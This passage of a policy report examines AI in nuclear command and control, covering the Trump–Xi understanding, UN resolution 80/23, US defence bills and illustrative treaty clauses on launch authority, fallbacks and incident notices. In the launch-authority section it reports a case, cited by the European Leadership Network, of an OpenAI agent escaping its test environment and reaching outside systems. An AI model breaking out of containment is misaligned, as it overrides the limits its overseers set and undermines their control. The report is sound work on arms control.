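India's wording is fairly broad. Decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include raising the alert level or moving missiles out of their bases, and either step could frighten an adversary before anyone had decided to fire.

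### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses the administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI". The channel resembles the hotline Jiang proposed, although the fact sheet does not describe it as military.

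The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, also quotes another description he gave of the agreement: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

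Bessent's statement covers more weapons than the 2024 statement did. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major military operation, but so would a conventional attack on another state's missile silos, which Biden and Xi did not address. However, Bessent described a much weaker form of control. A person who only presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on is still involved in every shot. Bessent even assumes in his first sentence that AI makes the decisions.

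No agreed text has appeared. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. China's own account does contain a sentence on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Romanian summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that Xi wanted more communication and coordination for this purpose. In both versions, this is Xi's proposal about AI in general. The sentence does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed.

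The Chinese account does not confirm Bessent's, but the two are compatible, because leaders often agree on things in conversation that they leave out of their published summaries. Trump described a plan for the future. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries were "going to do some joint guardrails", and reports that nobody has given details or dates. Trump had just told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

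TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations are "major" and how much the human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A rule requiring only human involvement would not prevent this, because the commander would still give the order.

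For now, the 2024 statement is the more useful of the two. It covers only one step, but its wording is fixed, so other governments can quote it back to Washington or Beijing. A separate meeting on the same trip, the first between Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, may offer a chance to improve on it. According to KJZZ, the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

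### General Assembly resolution 80/23

Most of the world's governments have asked for more than the nuclear states have offered. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), or resolution 80/23, passed on 1 December 2025. It has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly acts instead of giving its reasons:

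1. The Assembly "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are gone.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states about these measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
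3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

The first paragraph is broader than the Biden–Xi wording because it covers whole systems, and broader than the 2022 paper because it lacks the qualifier "critical". The most useful word in the text may turn out to be "operationalizing", in the second paragraph. A government that repeated its slogan about human control would affirm the principle without explaining how its officers put it into practice.

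The resolution does not define human control, oversight or AI. It also does not mention early warning, so a government could argue that its satellites and radars fall outside "command, control and communications". The drafters understood the problem of bad advice, since the preamble refers to "induced distortions in decision-making environments", shorter response times and automation bias, but they did not turn any of these concerns into a specific requirement.

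The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. Support had grown slightly since 6 November, when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

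According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China reasoned along similar lines. They are right that the text leaves this out, since its preamble welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament but does not mention AI that could recognise a false alarm. This is a weak reason for voting against it, though, because the first paragraph explicitly allows for command systems that include AI and only calls for human control over them. The three Western governments had promised much the same in 2022, and the preamble quotes the French and British version of that promise with approval.

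Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. That argument is less persuasive because in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it.

Pakistan made the strongest objection. It said the resolution left out risks outside nuclear command systems and overlooked differences in how states manage those systems and disclose information about them. Conventional strikes on warning radars are one such risk. A state with a small arsenal has more to lose by describing its command procedures than a state that always has submarines at sea.

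The United States may have objected to the forum as much as to the content. On the same day in November 2025, it voted in committee against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 to 5. According to Klare, the US delegation said that the broader resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states opposed resolution 80/23 because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. If so, their votes suggest that they care about the wording, but nuclear states have voted against disarmament resolutions so often that it is hard to tell.

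The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons agreed on a declaration at the treaty's first review conference, held in New York, on 4 December 2026. They warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command "and early warning systems" could increase the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Naming early warning closes one gap in resolution 80/23. But the nine nuclear-armed states do not accept the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all of them boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that the conference had nevertheless influenced nuclear powers. Parke's examples were a British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a French law on compensation for test victims, neither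 of which concerns AI.

### American law

Congress is the only legislature in this comparison that has written the principle of human control into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the need for "positive human actions" when officers carry out the president's nuclear decisions. It does not mention the warning and advice that inform those decisions, so a future administration could withdraw the US promise about them without contradicting the clause. The wording "should not" is also weaker than "may not", which Congress usually uses for prohibitions.

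The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, would go further. Liang reports that it would categorically bar AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The committee took most of its language from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that mentions only the decision to launch. Adding "detonation" could matter for an uncrewed weapon that leaves port on a person's order and reaches its target days later, because software could otherwise decide whether to set off the warhead.

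Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. The quoted wording is narrower, because it keeps AI out of only the decision. Software could still assess the attack beforehand and carry out the launch afterwards. The committee also left out the ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The draft is therefore closer to the Biden–Xi statement than to the promise the United States made in 2022.

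The Coons–Reed bill is limited in two other ways. It binds the secretary of defense, not the president, although this may make little difference because the Pentagon runs the equipment. Its prohibitions also apply "except as may be provided in another statute". Congress can always repeal the ban in a later law, but this phrase would let an existing or obscure provision override it without an open repeal.

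**Manual control.** The committee's draft covers this in more detail than any other text. It would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and stop them. Systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Liang points out that the office that checks whether these systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

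These requirements would not necessarily last or apply to nuclear warning. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo on the Coons–Reed bill, which would require the Pentagon to have a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Similarly, the bill itself would let the secretary exempt a weapon from the rules on continuous human supervision after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days. This is defensible for a system that shoots down drones, because crews can test it hundreds of times against real targets, but developers cannot test nuclear warning software against real attacks.

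The bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from its main requirements, so it would not apply them to a program that merges radar and satellite data. The bill's separate rules for AI "capabilities" might still cover such a program, but the drafters should settle this before anyone relies on those rules to protect a warning centre.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it orders the department to prepare for AI agents across the organisation "at scale and speed". These aims are compatible with the limits on nuclear use, but they make it more likely that general-purpose AI will feed into nuclear advice unnoticed, as Shanahan warned.

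None of this is law yet. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defence act in July 2026, while disputes over total spending and the war with Iran kept the committee's version from passing the Senate. Staff began negotiating a compromise in September, and in mid-November the leaders of the two armed services committees hoped to agree on one within weeks. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that, as of 5 December, members were still arguing over provisions on military cooperation with Israel. The negotiators could keep the AI provisions, weaken them or drop them, and it is uncertain whether Trump would sign the result.

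### Legal force and fallbacks

No nuclear-armed state has accepted a treaty obligation to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper and the 2026 reports were submitted to a treaty conference, and such submissions do not become part of the treaty. The Biden–Xi statement was a joint political declaration, and the Trump–Xi understanding has no text. RSIS confirms that resolution 80/23 is not legally binding, although it uses the verb "demands".

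A government's public statements can sometimes bind it legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had taken on a legal obligation when its leaders publicly announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and anyone could detect a breach of France's promise. It would be much harder to hold a government to its statements on AI, because nobody outside the government could tell whether people still had a "decisive role", and the government could always say that they did.

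Section 1638 is law, but it is a statement of policy, so it contains little that officials must obey or courts could enforce. The Senate committee's ban, by contrast, would prohibit the Pentagon from taking a specific action, though it would bind only the United States and Congress could repeal it.

None of these texts requires a fallback that works without AI. A government could keep all of these promises by having a leader decide, officers supervise the AI that assesses attacks, and crews turn the keys. It could still send sensor data only to the AI and retire the last officers able to read that data themselves. If the AI then failed during an alarm, people would still control the weapons, but they would have almost no way to find out whether an attack was under way.

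The Senate committee's requirement for manual control comes closest to a promise of fallback procedures that work without AI. With a drone, manual control means an operator can take over the steering or call off the attack. But switching off a warning program achieves little unless officers can assess the sensor data without it. The testing rules in the Coons–Reed bill cover whether operators can deactivate a system's functions, but not whether they can do the system's job themselves afterwards.

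## What a treaty would require

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration from a meeting at the Vatican in July, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. No government would call its own use of AI reckless, so a ban in those words would change little. A useful treaty needs duties specific enough for a government to know when it has broken them. It must also require a fallback that works without AI, which no existing pledge does.

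The sample wordings in the clauses below are illustrations. Most of the ideas come from published proposals, and any exceptions are noted in the relevant clause.

### The 1971 agreement

The closest precedent is the Accidents Measures Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces it to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Early in those talks, the two delegations found that they were both worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups alongside the main negotiations, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. The two governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September 1971, nearly eight months before they agreed on any limits to the weapons.

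In Article 1 each country promised to "maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary, its existing organizational and technical arrangements" against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Three other articles require a country to notify the other:

- immediately, after an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war
- immediately, if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something interferes with that system or its communications, and this could create a risk of war
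- in advance, if it plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory towards the other country

Urgent messages were to go over the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

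The agreement worked without inspections partly because Article 1 set no standard that inspectors could have checked. The words "as it deems necessary" let each government judge its own safeguards. Both governments already wanted to prevent launches they had not ordered, so the duty was a light burden. The notices were easier to check, because a missile flying towards the other country would appear on that country's warning sensors and a missing notice would be obvious.

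In 1985 the two governments also signed a "common understanding" on the agreement during a session of the commission that reviewed their arms control treaties. This was routine maintenance, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* quotes an American official as saying that such understandings "break no new ground". A 1987 treaty set up centres in both capitals to exchange notices. A 1988 agreement extended the duty to announce launches, which had covered only some long-range missiles, as Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains.

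The 1971 text leaves a serious gap for a treaty on AI to fill, because it probably does not require a country to report a false warning from an AI program. It was in force during the false alarm of November 1979, but its duty to report warning problems probably did not apply. The sensors had detected no unidentified objects and nobody had interfered with them; the fault was inside NORAD's computers. Another article covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", but under it a country only "may" inform the other.

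### Three sets of proposals

The most detailed recent proposals differ mainly in how much their writers expect governments to accept. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for SIPRI, proposes small steps through existing forums. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants legal obligations. He set out the details in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, and added independent audits in a September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), the European Leadership Network's commentary on the laureates' text, proposes a middle course in which governments build habits of cooperation that a treaty could later make binding.

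| | Su and colleagues (SIPRI) | Kimball (Arms Control Association) | European Leadership Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | National declarations and talks in existing forums | Ideally a binding agreement, otherwise coordinated commitments | Confidence-building now, while treaty talks proceed |
| Launch | Ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems | Human approval, with warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority | Leaders with the authority and time to disregard AI |
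| Nuclear targeting | Testing and safety standards, no specific ban | No AI in choosing targets | No specific rule |
| Oversight | Fail-safe reviews that cover AI failures | Regular reports to an expert body, independent audits | Repeated fail-safe reviews |
| Incidents | Hotlines for AI-related operations | No specific channel | Procedures for AI incidents, regular hotline tests |
| Alert posture | Risks of launch on warning as an opening for talks | An end to plans for prompt retaliation | Forces that take longer to launch |

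A fail-safe review is a state's own periodic, independent examination of how its nuclear systems could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. A state might learn from such a review that its warning centre could not work without AI. But none of the three proposals requires the centre to be able to work without AI, or gives the leader a right to see evidence that has not been processed by AI.

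### Definitions

The treaty should ban launching by machine whether or not the machine uses AI. Soviet engineers built the Perimeter launch system before machine learning was useful for the job, so a treaty that mentioned only AI would permit a copy of it. The fallback clause does need to define AI. Officers cannot assess a warning without computers, so the clause has to specify which programs they must be able to do without.

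- Weak: Artificial intelligence means software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence.
- Strong: A machine-learning system is any program whose behaviour results partly from training on data, including one that developers have stopped training or have copied into fixed rules.

Under the weak definition, a government could argue that detecting missiles doesn't require human intelligence, because computers have helped with it since the 1950s. The end of the strong definition is meant to stop engineers from training a program, copying the thresholds it learned into an ordinary table and declaring the table to be conventional software. Engineers could still get around the definition by having an AI coding assistant write the fixed rules, so the treaty would also have to require records of the tools used to write them.

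"Strategic weapon" can keep its broad meaning, which includes non-nuclear weapons able to disable a state's nuclear forces, if the treaty limits which clauses apply to those weapons. The launch and fallback clauses would apply to nuclear weapons, and the attack clause to anything aimed at another state's nuclear forces or command. Su and colleagues point out that a government could call an autonomous drone conventional and later fit it with a nuclear warhead. They suggest that a ban on autonomous nuclear systems might therefore have to cover all platforms that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads. This would close the loophole, but it would also forbid some drones that no one intends to arm with nuclear weapons.

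The treaty's definition of a fallback should cover cancelling an order and require that crews have tested the procedure.

### Launch authority

Almost everyone who writes on the subject wants to keep machines from authorising a launch. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, advises against automated retaliation, which it considers highly risky.

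- Weak: A human being shall make the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Strong: No machine may authorise a nuclear launch, choose the response or pass launch authority from one person to another. An authorised person must decide after receiving the warning and must be free to decide against launching.

Perimeter might satisfy the weak wording. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the system gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer if senior commanders stay silent for a set time after its sensors report an attack. A person then decides whether to launch, but the system determines who that person is, which the strong wording would forbid. Leaders could still name a successor in advance, as long as another person rather than a timer established that the leaders were dead or out of reach.

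A government could defeat the strong wording by giving a duty officer the legal right to refuse and then drilling that officer to approve every recommendation within ten seconds. Kimball's physical gap between warning AI and launch authority has a similar weakness, since an officer could copy the AI's conclusion from one screen to another, but it would still stop a software fault or an intruder from reaching the launch system directly. The European Leadership Network cites a recent case as a reason for such barriers, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The case shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a model could break into nuclear command.

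Another article in War on the Rocks favours a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch over a promise of human oversight alone. A ceiling would cover every cause, including human error, but compliance would be hard to prove. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, a state would need about 3,000 years without an accidental launch to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per thousand years. In practice, engineers would have to estimate the probability from models of their own system, and a government could choose assumptions that kept the estimate below the ceiling.

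### Information and the means to refuse

Under the European Leadership Network's proposed minimum for human control, decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and keep the authority and time to disregard it. That would make a good treaty clause, but a leader who challenges an assessment needs something to compare it with. A treaty could therefore also require a source of information that does not use AI, though this is an illustration and not part of the network's proposal.

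- Weak: Each party shall ensure that its decision-makers have adequate and reliable information.
- Strong: Before ordering a launch, the decision-maker must hear from an officer who has assessed data from at least one sensor that no machine-learning system has filtered, combined or summarised. The briefing must identify every assessment that AI produced and must include waiting as an option.

Any government would say that its information was adequate. It could also follow the strong wording but make the second opinion worthless by showing the officer the AI's conclusion first. An officer who has just read "attack, 97% confidence" will probably find signs of an attack in the radar data. The warning centre should therefore record the officer's judgement before showing them the AI's answer.

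This clause also needs an exception, because no government would accept a rule that let an enemy prevent retaliation by destroying one radar. The clause could stop applying once people had confirmed nuclear explosions on the state's territory. Allowing software to make that confirmation would defeat the clause's purpose.

A leader has no real option to wait if waiting would mean losing most of the country's weapons, and no treaty wording can change that. Whether the weapons would survive depends on the country's forces and how they are kept.

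### Keeping the fallback

The duty to keep a fallback is also an illustration. Higgins recommended, for the United States alone, that warning systems stay able to work without AI. The duty extends that recommendation to all parties and to every step up to cancelling an order.

- Weak: Each party shall maintain, as it deems necessary, procedures for operating without AI.
- Strong: Each party shall keep enough trained people on every shift, at every nuclear warning and command centre, to assess a warning and to send or cancel an order with all machine-learning systems off. Each centre shall do this in a drill every month and correct any failure before the next.

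A weak treaty would copy the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, which required each side to maintain its safeguards "as it deems necessary", so a government could comply by deciding that nothing was necessary. That was tolerable in 1971 because both sides already had safeguards and wanted to keep them. The same wording would work less well for a fallback that operates without AI, because it costs money every year, looks useless while the AI is working, and decays without anyone deciding to abolish it.

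Under the strong version, a centre could pass its monthly drill by switching off the AI on a quiet night, with its best crew on duty and no simulated attack. The treaty or a technical annex should therefore require the drills to simulate both attacks and false alarms, and to rotate through all the crews.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, large technology companies promised what became known as a kill switch for AI models whose risks had become intolerable. Su and colleagues suggest a similar shutdown mechanism for nuclear systems. Shutting down warning software would help only if people could take over its work.

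### Attacks on nuclear command

Melanie Sisson proposed that only people should start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command, and Tianjiao Jiang proposed a red line against autonomous attacks of this kind. This report extends the rule to missiles, drones and other physical attacks as an illustration.

- Weak: No AI system may start an attack on another party's nuclear command system.
- Strong: A named official must approve each attack on another party's nuclear forces, warning sensors or command links. The approval must identify the target and expire within a day. Software must stop and ask before it enters a further network that may serve nuclear command.

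A commander could comply with the weak wording by ordering a software agent, on the first day of a war, to disrupt all enemy military communications and find the targets itself. An official could get round the strong wording by signing several hundred approvals every morning without reading them. Requiring the official to record what else each target is used for would slow this down and leave evidence of carelessness for the state's own investigators.

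The laureates' declaration calls on states to prevent all cyber operations against nuclear command. A total ban would be easier to interpret in a crisis than a partial one, because any intrusion would be a breach, no matter who or what started it. But it would also forbid much of the spying that nuclear powers do on each other, so they would probably sign it only if they intended to violate it. A narrower ban that states would obey seems more useful.

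Su and colleagues would add rules about how AI-equipped forces behave near each other, modelled on the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Their examples of potentially provocative conduct include a plan by the United States, Britain and Australia to test algorithms that track Chinese submarines from sonar data, and the photographing of an American naval base in Virginia in May 2024 by a Chinese satellite thought to carry AI processors. Underwater rules could build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. A minimum distance between drones and missile submarines would be hard to apply, though, because navies keep these submarines' positions secret.

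### Incident notices

The European Leadership Network wants channels for AI incidents, as do Su and colleagues, who think one could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. The treaty would also need to specify when a party must send a message, because having a channel does not oblige anyone to use it.

- Weak: A party may inform the others of an AI incident when it considers this useful.
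- Strong: A party must notify the others within 15 minutes if a false warning raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, or if its software acts against another party's networks without authority. It may send the details later.

The strong wording deliberately leaves out the cause of a false warning. Nobody may know in the first 15 minutes whether AI caused it, and a government that had to decide this before reporting would have a reason to wait. The term "alert level" leaves a loophole. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines in less than two minutes. A government could call such a step a routine precaution, leave its official alert level unchanged and report nothing. A list of visible actions, such as starting bomber engines or moving launchers out of their garrisons, would be harder to dispute.

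States will worry that notices reveal weaknesses in their systems, so the first message should be short. They will also worry that an attacker could falsely report a software fault to gain a few minutes. Officers who receive a notice should therefore check it against their own sensors.

### Review and withdrawal

The 1971 agreement has no end date, and its parties consult only when both agree to. That suited locks and warning radars, which changed slowly, but software can change between one meeting and the next. Kimball proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts, who would also consider further limits.

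- Weak: The parties shall consult on new technology as necessary.
- Strong: Experts from all parties shall meet every year, and also before any party gives AI a new role in nuclear warning, planning or communications. They may update the technical definitions without reopening the treaty.

A government could avoid the extra meeting by introducing the AI's new role gradually, through many small software updates. If each party brought a list of everything its AI does to the yearly meeting, the others could find such changes by comparing it with the previous year's list. Advance notice will be the hardest part to agree on, because governments would be revealing their plans to rivals.

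Published proposals on AI and nuclear weapons offer little guidance on withdrawal, but other treaties provide models. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger their supreme interests. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice, and a member that is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. The second rule would be a much stronger model because the temptation to automate is likely to be greatest during a war. Under either rule, a state could build and test an automatic launch system while it was a member, give notice, and activate the system on the day it left. The launch clause should therefore ban building and testing such a system as well as using it.

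### Why a state would sign, and why it might cheat

A state's human safeguards protect its rival as much as itself, because the missiles from a false alarm in one country land in the other. Some invented numbers show how this differs from a limit on warheads. Suppose that each of two states has a 0.1% chance per year of launching by mistake without good safeguards and a 0.02% chance with them, and that a launch by either destroys both. Then

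yearly risk ≈ chance that A launches by mistake + chance that B launches by mistake

With no safeguards on either side, the risk is about 0.2% a year, or 9.5% over fifty years. The fifty-year risk falls to 5.8% if only state A adopts safeguards, and to 2% if state B does too. A's safeguards make it safer even if B cheats, whereas a state that keeps to a warhead limit while the other cheats may fall behind. B's safeguards reduce A's risk about as much as A's own do, but A cannot install them, so it has a reason to offer B something in return for adopting them.

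This leaves out the fear of responding too slowly. A leader who believes that a first strike could destroy the country's missiles, or kill everyone able to give an order, may think a human check will lose the war. Su and colleagues warn that the fear of falling behind in AI could push a state to automate its nuclear forces further or to adopt launch on warning. The fear will be strongest in states with few submarines or mobile missiles, and it could spread to other states during a crisis.

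An automatic retaliation system cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so a government that wanted one for deterrence would have to reveal that it was breaking the treaty. A secret system could still reassure the government's own leaders, as Perimeter may have done.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If this is right, the launch ban would be easy to keep and would prevent relatively little, though it would still be a useful precaution against a frightened government. Breaches of the fallback clause are much more likely, because a few years of tight budgets could cause them without any decision to cheat. States would be most directly tempted to break the attack clause, because finding and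 destroying missiles faster brings an immediate military advantage. Allowing such attacks with human approval is less ambitious than banning them, but states would gain less by breaking the rule.

### Alert postures

A change in alert posture can give a leader hours to make a decision that would otherwise have to be made in minutes. A rule about AI can improve that decision but doesn't add time. In 1979 American officers dismissed the false alarm in less than six minutes. Petrov became certain after 23 minutes that his was false, and the conference of 3 June 1980 ended after 32. If every missile had needed an hour of preparation, all three alarms would have been over before anyone could have fired. None of them involved machine learning. A built-in delay may matter more than any of the clauses on AI because it protects against errors from people, chips and AI, and a treaty can require it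 without defining AI.

States can lengthen the time before a launch in two ways. They can change their plans by promising not to launch on warning and no longer rehearsing it. This takes little effort, but other states can't see the change and a leader can reverse it in a moment. They can also change the equipment so that a launch takes hours or days, which specialists call de-alerting. For example, they can store warheads apart from missiles or block the switches that open the silos.

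- Weak: The parties shall seek to extend the time available for nuclear decisions.
- Strong: No party may keep a land-based nuclear missile able to launch within 24 hours.

A government could obey the strong clause by moving its fastest missiles from silos to ships. A better clause would cover all weapons an enemy could destroy in a first strike, since these create the pressure to launch early.

The laureates, Kimball and the European Leadership Network all want states to move in this direction. India has sponsored a UN resolution on de-alerting since 1998, and in October 2026 it said it was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. A first-use ban would not by itself stop a state from launching on a false warning,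 because its leaders would believe the other side had attacked first.

Correll objected to de-alerting American land-based missiles because they are the most responsive part of the force. A harder objection to answer is that in a crisis both sides might rush to make their missiles ready, and the one that finished first would have a few hours in which its rival was still exposed. The preparations themselves could look like the start of an attack. The danger is smallest for a state with submarines at sea, because it can retaliate while its silo missiles are off alert and does not need to make them ready first. A treaty could therefore start with the silo missiles of states that have such submarines. The submarines could still launch, but a leader whose submarines will survive has little reason to use them on an uncertain warning.

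Governments show little sign of wanting this. Su and colleagues find that states have kept postures such as launch on warning and, if anything, appear more committed to them. The researchers see a possible opening in many governments' worry that AI could introduce errors into such launch decisions.

### Statement, small agreement or wide treaty

A political statement is the quickest form, but it is easy to drop. Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence in 2024, and Trump and Xi could add the European Leadership Network's minimum for human control without involving a legislature. However, the first version of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 promised human control over nuclear decisions, and the published version does not. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because leaders can change them. A statement endorsed by the UN Security Council, which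 Su and colleagues suggest, would be somewhat more awkward to abandon.

An agreement between the United States and China could build on the incident channel they promised in September 2026, but it would leave out Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals as well as Perimeter and Poseidon. The five recognised nuclear powers already meet regularly, and the European Leadership Network wants them to agree on a common agenda covering human control, incident messages and the handling of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. An agreement among the five would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The five also have trouble agreeing. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without a consensus, and according to Kimball the five had removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.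 An agreement on accidents would commit them to much less, and the 1971 text had the added advantage of taking effect on signature.

A treaty open to all states would take longest. A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a promise of more talks over two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. Nuclear weapons are a more sensitive subject, so a treaty on them open to all states is unlikely to be agreed any faster.

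But different clauses need different members. The clauses on launch authority and fallbacks are needed only for the nine states that can launch nuclear weapons, while many more states can damage a nuclear command system. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers with AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025. The most practical plan is probably a short agreement among two to five nuclear powers, modeled on the 1971 agreement, with the attack clause in a separate protocol that any state can join. A country fighting a nuclear power may refuse to join the protocol, because the bombers that attack it are often also part of that power's nuclear force.

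### Voluntary measures or disarmament

Some specialists think that a treaty is the wrong tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* favours limits that states impose on themselves, because agreements to restrict AI would be hard to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that countries may be unable to check whether others keep their nuclear weapons under human control, and proposes a national framework for assessing the risks. A government can also adopt its own limits at once, adjust them as the technology changes and make them stricter than anything a rival would sign. The US government also objected to a UN resolution in 2025 on the grounds that international rules could grow into centralised control of the technology.

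The argument is persuasive for the fallback, which benefits a state that keeps it whether or not other states do. The United States should not wait for China before making sure its own officers can read a radar. The argument is weaker for incident notices, because a government needs to know in advance what a message means and who will answer it. It fails for alert postures when a state will not take its missiles off alert unless a rival does the same.

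Supporters of disarmament object because they want nuclear weapons eliminated, not only kept under human control. The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and nuclear command calls elimination the only absolute guarantee against their use. Parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons went further in December 2026. According to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, their declaration calls it "imperative" to end reliance on these weapons immediately. This view has already affected negotiations. When the United States sought support for its 2023 declaration, officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned the sentence on human control. They privately feared that it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that the sentence was omitted because of the officials' doubts.

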